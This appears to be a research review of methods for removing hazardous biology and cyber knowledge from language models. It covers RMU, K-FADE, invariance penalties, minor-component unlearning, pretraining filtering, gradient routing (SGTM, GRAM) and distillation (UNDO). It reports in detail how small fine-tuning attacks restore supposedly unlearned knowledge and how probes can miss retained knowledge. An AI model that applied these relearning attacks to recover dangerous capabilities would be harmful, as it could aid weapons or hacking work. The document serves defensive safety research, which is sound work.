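Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain loss was making the unlearning methods less effective. On a set of historical dates, they strengthened RMU until the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to keep, the same as guessing. Fine-tuning still brought back much of its accuracy on the held-out dates, so RMU had not removed the facts even when it was strong enough to ruin the model's general usefulness.

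In another experiment, the researchers deliberately hid knowledge in a model. They froze its upper half and taught the lower half a set of invented birthdays, until the model scored 98% on them. Then they froze the lower half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the upper half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Training on some of these hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%.

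An adversary in the middle of a language model could produce the opposite pattern, with the facts surviving in the upper layers.

### Precise unlearning is still fragile

Those experiments date from 2024, and developers have since become better at removing hazardous knowledge without damaging the rest of the model. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, present one of the most precise methods, called K-FADE. Its basic step is

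θ ← θ + η G⁻¹ ∇L_F

where L_F rises as the hazardous text becomes less likely. G is a matrix that estimates how much each change to the weights would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. Suppose two weights have the same gradient, but the retain predictions are 100 times more sensitive to the first. If the weights don't interact, K-FADE moves the second weight 100 times further. The full matrix would be far too large to store, so the method uses a compressed approximation.

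On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps lowered the biology score from 64.3% to 30.1% and the MMLU score by 1.2 points. K-FADE also changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less than RMU did.

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on each of three kinds of text: general encyclopedia articles, harmless biology papers and a small part of the forget set. They did the same to models treated with RMU and with ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless, fluent answers on hazardous subjects. Nearly all of the biology performance returned. Encyclopedia text alone restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE resisted the encyclopedia text somewhat better but failed against the biology papers. The team states that the method doesn't protect open-weight models.

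A company that keeps its weights private can partly restore the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. It saves the change that K-FADE made to the weights and adds it again after the fine-tuning, which takes little compute. This lowered the biology score again even when the fine-tuning had used the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. It doesn't help against an attacker who has downloaded the weights, because the attacker can leave the update out.

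K-FADE changed only layers 3 to 6 in these tests, and RMU also edits only a few neighbouring layers. This may partly explain why both are so easy to reverse, but NPO, which isn't limited to a few layers, also lost most of its effect.

### What an audit of the features can predict

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured how much a model's features still reveal about whether a text belongs to the forget set. A domain-label adversary predicts nearly the same thing, so the audit measures something close to what gradient reversal tries to remove.

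Researchers trained linear probes on the final features of the original model and the unlearned one, then estimated the information the two sets share, which they call residual knowledge. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits.

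Models with more residual knowledge were generally easier to attack. In three families of models, the correlation between residual knowledge and the success of fine-tuning attacks was between 0.60 and 0.71, which accounts for at most about half of the variation. RMU scored best in the audit but was the easiest to reverse in Łucki and colleagues' tests. The audit and those tests used different data, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added in fine-tuning, like those in TOFU, can be easier to remove.

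RMU's figure might also be low because the method scrambled the features of every invented author, not only the forgotten ones. In that case, a probe couldn't tell the two groups apart.

The estimates are rough. For a given original model, the information removed and the information left should add up to the same total with every unlearning method, but on the Llama model the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU.

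A high score in such an audit is still good reason to distrust a model, but a low one is less reassuring, especially if the unlearning method trains the features to produce low scores, as gradient reversal does.

### Evidence that unlearning can resist fine-tuning

#### Invariance to unrelated tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty to an existing unlearning loss:

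L_unlearn(θ) + λ (∂ℓ/∂w)², evaluated at w = 1

Here ℓ is the model's loss on an unrelated task (school mathematics problems in most of their tests), and w is a dummy number that multiplies the model's output. The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce ℓ. The idea comes from invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that work with the same classifier in every training environment. Wang and colleagues treat later fine-tuning as one more environment.

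They fine-tuned the unlearned models on six ordinary tasks, such as classifying news and detecting paraphrases, until accuracy on the task levelled off. In a separate attack, they trained the models once on 60 examples from the forget set. The table converts their results for Zephyr-7B into accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, with recovered shares in brackets. The original model scored 64%. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimization, trains a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on the unlearning.

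| Method | Before attack | Average over six unrelated tasks | After 60 forget examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32 | 58 (81%) | 64 (100%) |
| RMU with invariance penalty | 32 | 35 (9%) | 46 (44%) |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | – | 40 (20%) |
| NPO | 48 | 53 (31%) | 63 (94%) |
| NPO with invariance penalty | 44 | 44 (none) | 50 (30%) |
| NPO with SAM | 44 | – | 46 (10%) |

The invariance penalty protects well against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, including tasks that weren't used in its training, and the models still learn these tasks about as well as before. This would help a company whose customers fine-tune for innocent reasons. The penalty is much weaker against someone who fine-tunes on hazardous text, and that attack was tested with only a single pass over 60 examples.

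It is also not obvious why the penalty works so well, since it constrains only one number, the scale of the output, while fine-tuning can change billions of weights. Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how the weights move. Fine-tuning an ordinary NPO model moved its weights partly against the direction of unlearning, with a cosine similarity of −0.41. With the penalty, the similarity was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights almost at right angles to the direction of unlearning and mostly did not reverse it.

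#### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is closer to gradient reversal because it also trains the model against an adversary with access to its internal features. The LAT adversary disturbs these features during training, and the model learns to suppress the unwanted behaviour anyway. A gradient-reversal adversary only reads the features.

Wang and colleagues compared LAT with other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same six unrelated tasks. The original model scored 72% on the biology questions. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 27% to 39% with NPO and from 28% to 36% with LAT. With TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, the score rose from 28% to 30%, and with NPO plus the invariance penalty it rose from 27% to 30%. LAT therefore helped only a little, but it took just 21 minutes to train, compared with about two hours for the invariance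 penalty and five days for TAR.

#### Minor components of the features

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation for why relearning is usually fast. A model's features vary a lot along a few directions, called the dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, called the minor components. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed less and recovered less.

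The paper derives an approximate formula for how much of the change along direction k an attack reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−aσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the features along that direction, T is the number of attack steps and a is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of the change in 10 steps along a direction with a variance of 1. Along a direction with a variance of 0.01, it would reverse only 2% in the same time and would need 1,000 steps to reach 90%.

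According to this formula, unlearning in minor components only delays an attacker. The paper also argues that gradients along these components differ from text to text and average out, so even a very long attack could not reliably rebuild those components. Both arguments assume the network is approximately linear, an assumption that becomes less accurate the more fine-tuning changes the network.

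The resulting method, minor component unlearning (MCU), deletes the dominant components from the features before calculating the unlearning loss. The table shows results from Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts, using a filtered set of WMDP biology questions. The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU. "MLP breaking" pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original direction, and CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) deletes dominant components from the weight updates.

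| Method | MMLU | Biology before attack | Biology after attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 58% |
| MLP breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 85% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 18% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 9% |

The last row is among the strongest published results on hazardous knowledge, because the attack is a rigorous test and the model kept almost all of its general ability. Most of the improvement on biology came from CIR. MCU made a larger difference on the cybersecurity questions, where it cut the recovered share from 45% to 18%, but MCU alone did little for RMU.

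MCU's results also depend on how many directions it deletes. When it deleted two, the biology score after the attack was 36.7%, worse than without MCU. When it deleted between four and 32, the score was 24% to 26%. SAM, which did well against Wang and colleagues' 60 examples, helped only inconsistently here.

The method's developers reported these results themselves, and TAR's early results also looked strong until Qi and colleagues changed a few details of the attacks. An independent team would need to try longer attacks and different ways of fine-tuning before anyone could rely on this protection.

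#### Reasoning about what to refuse

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, also report greater robustness to a variety of attacks. They train the model to reason about whether a question falls within the forbidden subject and to decline it if it does, and they add a gradient-ascent term to erase the content. A model that explains its refusal may behave more sensibly than one that produces gibberish. But much of the protection comes from the refusal, so robustness here would be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

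### Comparing attack budgets

Many teams have attacked RMU, and their results show how much the size and type of attack matter. All scores below are for WMDP's biology questions.

| Test of RMU | Attack data | Size of attack | Score before → after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Forget set | 5 examples, 3 passes | 29.9 → 62.4 | 94% |
| Łucki and colleagues | Harmless biology | 10 examples, 3 passes | 29.9 → 61.6 | 92% |
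| Wang and colleagues | Forget set | 60 examples, 1 pass | 32 → 64 | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Six unrelated tasks | Until task accuracy levels off | 32 → 58 | 81% |
| McKinney and colleagues | Encyclopedia, harmless biology or forget set | 200 steps, 1,600 examples | 30.4 → near original | Nearly all |
| Li, Wang and colleagues (gradient sealing) | Hazardous text | 125 steps, 2,000 examples | Ends at 34.8 | – |
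| Tamirisa and colleagues | Forget set, retain set or other hazardous text | 500 steps | 31.2 → 64.9 | 86% |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Four-fifths of the facts, tested on the rest | Not comparable | 26.7 → 49.8 | 62% |

The number of fine-tuning examples is a poor guide to the strength of an attack. In one test on Zephyr-7B, five examples restored almost all the hazardous knowledge, while in another test on the same model, 2,000 examples left RMU at 34.8%. The attacks also used different training settings and text, which evidently mattered more than the amount of data.

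RMU can therefore be used to check an attack's strength. If RMU survives, the attack is too weak to show that any other method is durable. The small attack used on REPO partly passed this check, since it restored 58% to 67% of the toxicity that RMU had removed from GPT-2 Medium.

If fine-tuning on 5 to 15 examples restores a model's knowledge of a whole subject, the model must have kept that knowledge. A failure to restore it is only weak evidence that the model would resist an attack, since an attacker can easily use more examples. Fine-tuning for hundreds of steps on hazardous text is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but some of the recovered score may come from new learning unless the test uses facts that weren't in that text.

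### What should carry over to gradient reversal

After unlearning with RMU, probes could not recover the answers from any layer, yet fine-tuning on ten examples undid almost all of the effect. Passing such probes should also be a poor sign of durable removal for gradient reversal, because training against an adversary does not rule out the same outcome.

Gradient reversal probably also shares the problem of limited coverage. Liao and colleagues found that a model trained with NPO stopped answering a biology question in English but still revealed the answer in Spanish. An adversary trained only on English text could leave the same gap.

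Deleting a single direction may not undo gradient reversal as easily as it undoes RMU. RMU moves the features of all hazardous text towards one vector, which gives an attacker an obvious target. Gradient reversal moves them towards the varied features that harmless text produces, so there is no common vector to delete. The same kind of attack on REPO recovered a third of the removed toxicity in one model and almost none in another, so the weakness may be smaller but hasn't disappeared.

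The speed of RMU's collapse may not carry over to gradient reversal, for a similar reason. RMU acts like a switch, so fine-tuning can undo the unlearning by disabling the part of the network that detects hazardous text. A model trained with gradient reversal may lack such a detector, since its features no longer mark the text as hazardous. But the retain loss requires the model to treat harmless text as before, so the lower layers may still have to recognise hazardous text in order to treat it differently, and fine-tuning could then disable that detector as well.

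Gradient reversal might be more durable than RMU, because a well-trained adversary should penalize any readable signal, including one in a minor component. In practice, though, the adversary probably learns to use the largest differences first, and the gradient it sends back may fade before the small ones matter. The work on minor components suggests that researchers could measure this directly by comparing the features before and after training to see which components changed.

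Developers could also use these defences with gradient reversal. The invariance penalty worked with both RMU, which changes features, and NPO, which changes outputs, and it can be added to a gradient-reversal loss without altering the adversary. The RMU results give some reason to expect protection against innocent fine-tuning, but much less against an attacker who has even 60 hazardous documents.

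## Models that never learned the capability: the standard for complete removal

Researchers have trained several models without the data that teaches a chosen capability, and fine-tuning attacks on these models show how much resistance an unlearning method has to match. Nobody appears to have compared gradient reversal with such models on hazardous knowledge.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw all the data, and others saw versions from which a filter had removed biology text relevant to weapons. The full filter works in two stages:

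1. A language model extracts key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, which clears more than 90% of documents.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the keywords flag, 8.42% of the pretraining data. The weak version does the same for most of training but uses the classifier in the final phase, which keeps some harmless science documents that the keywords flagged.

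The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions that never show the answer options side by side, and their general abilities showed no decline. They did slightly worse on ordinary multiple-choice questions than models that the team had trained normally and then modified with circuit breakers, so someone comparing only these scores might have preferred the circuit breakers.

Fine-tuning reversed that ranking. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly disabled the circuit breakers but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, because these models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

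The unfiltered model was fairly weak, since the team trained it only until it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Recent open-weight models score above 86%, so they have much more of this knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also left out TAR, the defence trained against simulated attacks, because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to train.

The team expects good training data to be the bottleneck for an attacker, because extra training steps cost little. Creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

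### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers in the forget set, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

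Removing facts from a model's weights cannot stop it from using those facts when it finds them through web search. Gradient reversal might help a little, because it changes how a model represents hazardous text from any source, but nobody has tested whether it does.

Filtering also seems much less effective against toxic language. Models pretrained without toxic and other harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models pretrained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can easily pick up a tendency such as toxicity because it needs no precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small number of documents.

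If they are right, REPO's results on toxic text are harder to judge, and its toxicity scores may be a poor guide to how well the method would remove facts.

### Routing gradients instead of reversing them

A filter has to recognise hazardous text reliably. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method the paper proposes, lets the model train on hazardous text but confines what it learns from that text to a few reserved weights, which the developer deletes afterwards.

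SGTM belongs to a family of methods called gradient routing. The name resembles gradient reversal, but the two work differently. Routing controls which weights a text can change:

θ ← θ − η (m × ∇L)

Here m is 1 for each weight that may learn from the text and 0 for every other weight. Routing uses no adversary and doesn't change the sign of any gradient. In the earlier one-weight example, ordinary descent moved w from 1 to 1.027, and gradient reversal moved it to 0.973. If routing blocked the update, w would stay at 1.

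SGTM reserves a few units in every layer and treats each text according to its label:

- Hazardous text passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
- Harmless text passes through with the reserved weights switched off and updates the others, so the model learns to manage without the reserved part.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole network in the usual way.

The largest test used a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all the data. The original data contained about 137 million biology tokens, and the last column compares the size of the fine-tuning attack with that figure.

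| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens in the attack | Share of original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter: no biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter: also no medicine, chemistry or environment | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

An attacker had to supply about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training had used, but less than a tenth as much against a model treated with RMU. The same test would show how much of the knowledge a gradient-reversal model had actually lost, on a scale from 50 steps (RMU) to 350 (a model that never learned it).

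SGTM's general predictions were slightly worse than those of the filtered models, which by itself could slow relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability matched SGTM's. Later in the attack, SGTM recovered at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model, so its small lead over that model may not reflect better removal.

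The clearer advantage is that the method tolerates missing labels. In another experiment, the team trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, intending to remove the Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or about 144 million tokens. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them too.

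These models are too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the results measure only how well each model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

### GRAM: one model with several removable subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), was developed at AE Studio with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each dual-use subject. A virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (in half of the batches in the main experiment). A developer can later delete any combination of modules, so four subjects give 16 versions of the model from a single training run.

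The team measured a model's knowledge of a subject by its compute ratio. This is the fraction of an ordinary training run on all the data that a model needs to predict the subject equally well, so a ratio of 1 means no loss of knowledge. In a test on children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines had a ratio of 0.65 on them, and GRAM without the corresponding module had 0.61. Complete removal doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because general knowledge of language carries over to the missing subject. If a model scores far below one never trained on the subject, the unlearning method has probably damaged the model or taught it to avoid the subject.

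A more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The attack fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on text about the removed subject as uncertain as possible, lost most of its effect.

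This attack was small, using little more than 1% as much text on each subject as the original training. It was enough to show that MaxEnt had not fully removed the knowledge, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal was more robust in larger models. Part of this trend comes from the test, because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. They add that the larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

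Like SGTM, GRAM still works well when some labels are missing. When the team removed the labels from half of the data, the average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. It isn't known how later instruction training would affect the separation between modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

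### Distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights

All these methods have to start before pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to get similar durability from a model that already has the capability.

They began with an idealised form of unlearning. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they attacked both models with 500 steps of training on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it, although its outputs before the attack had shown no ability in Korean.

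The team also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the same predictions (distillation). This student relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Before the attack, its outputs matched the bilingual model's, so the difference in relearning speed must have come from their starting weights.

Gradient reversal adds a condition on the features, but it also starts from trained weights and adjusts them only until the adversary fails. The experiment therefore suggests that even if adversarial training fully succeeds, the model might relearn the capability quickly.

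Lee and colleagues next distilled models that had undergone ordinary unlearning with MaxEnt, RMU or gradient ascent with a retain loss. Every distilled model resisted relearning better than the one it copied, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Before distillation, the RMU model still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt model. A model distilled from the RMU model can inherit both the remaining unwanted ability and the weaker addition and subtraction.

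#### A cheaper version

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. This method is called UNDO, and it sets the student's starting weights to

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0 the student starts as the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. The student then learns to copy the unlearned model's predictions. A larger α makes the result more durable but the repair longer.

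At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures come from the language and arithmetic tests, but UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

#### Whether it could rescue gradient reversal

Nobody appears to have combined gradient reversal with distillation. It should be possible in principle, since distillation needs only a teacher whose outputs lack the unwanted capability. If gradient reversal suppressed the capability well but left it in the weights, a student trained from scratch on the model's outputs would probably not inherit it.

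However, the student learns to copy the teacher's predictions, not its features. A student of the model in the theory section's yes-or-no example would therefore learn every hazardous answer, even though that model had defeated its domain-label adversary. Training against a task-label adversary would probably produce a better teacher, provided that the later layers could not produce the answers on their own. REPO acts more directly on the outputs, but its model still predicted toxic text well enough that a student might learn some of the toxicity.

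A developer who used distillation should judge gradient reversal mainly by whether the teacher's answers still contained any hazardous knowledge, and less by whether the teacher recovered the capability under fine-tuning.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a partial case in a released model

Moonshot AI used data removal on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises by trial and error, but kept general coding. Constantin reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the new model still made about five-sixths of the improvement it would have made without the removal.

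Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned and isn't strictly a never-trained control. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5.

Moonshot also said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which doesn't require removing the capability. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Nobody appears to have published a fine-tuning test of the released weights, so we don't know how much hacking data an attacker would need to regain the missing 9.5 points.

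The drop may also be small because hacking depends so much on ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find faults and test its own programs already has much of what it needs to write an exploit, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills.

### Cost, timing and entanglement

Filtering adds little compute to one training run. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.83% of the training compute, and filtering took a day and a half on 80 high-end GPUs. But with filtering, a developer who wants versions with different knowledge has to train each one separately. GRAM needs about the same training compute as one ordinary model, a fifth of the compute needed for the five filtered models in Roland and colleagues' comparison. SGTM is about 5% to 6% less efficient than ordinary training at teaching a model general knowledge.

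The larger drawback of filtering and routing is that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability only after training would have to start training again to use them. UNDO can be applied to a model that is already trained, but it takes most of the compute that retraining would. Gradient reversal would need only fine-tuning and a small adversary, which is the main practical reason to keep studying it despite the weak evidence that its effects last.

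The overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge limits every approach. On Wikipedia, the strict filter removed more biology than the weak one, but it also removed useful knowledge of medicine and chemistry. SGTM achieved a better compromise, but Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap heavily. With GRAM, a company that keeps its weights private can leave the virology module in place for vetted laboratories and delete it for everyone else. A developer who publishes the weights has to make one choice for all users, including whether to keep facts needed for both vaccines and weapons.
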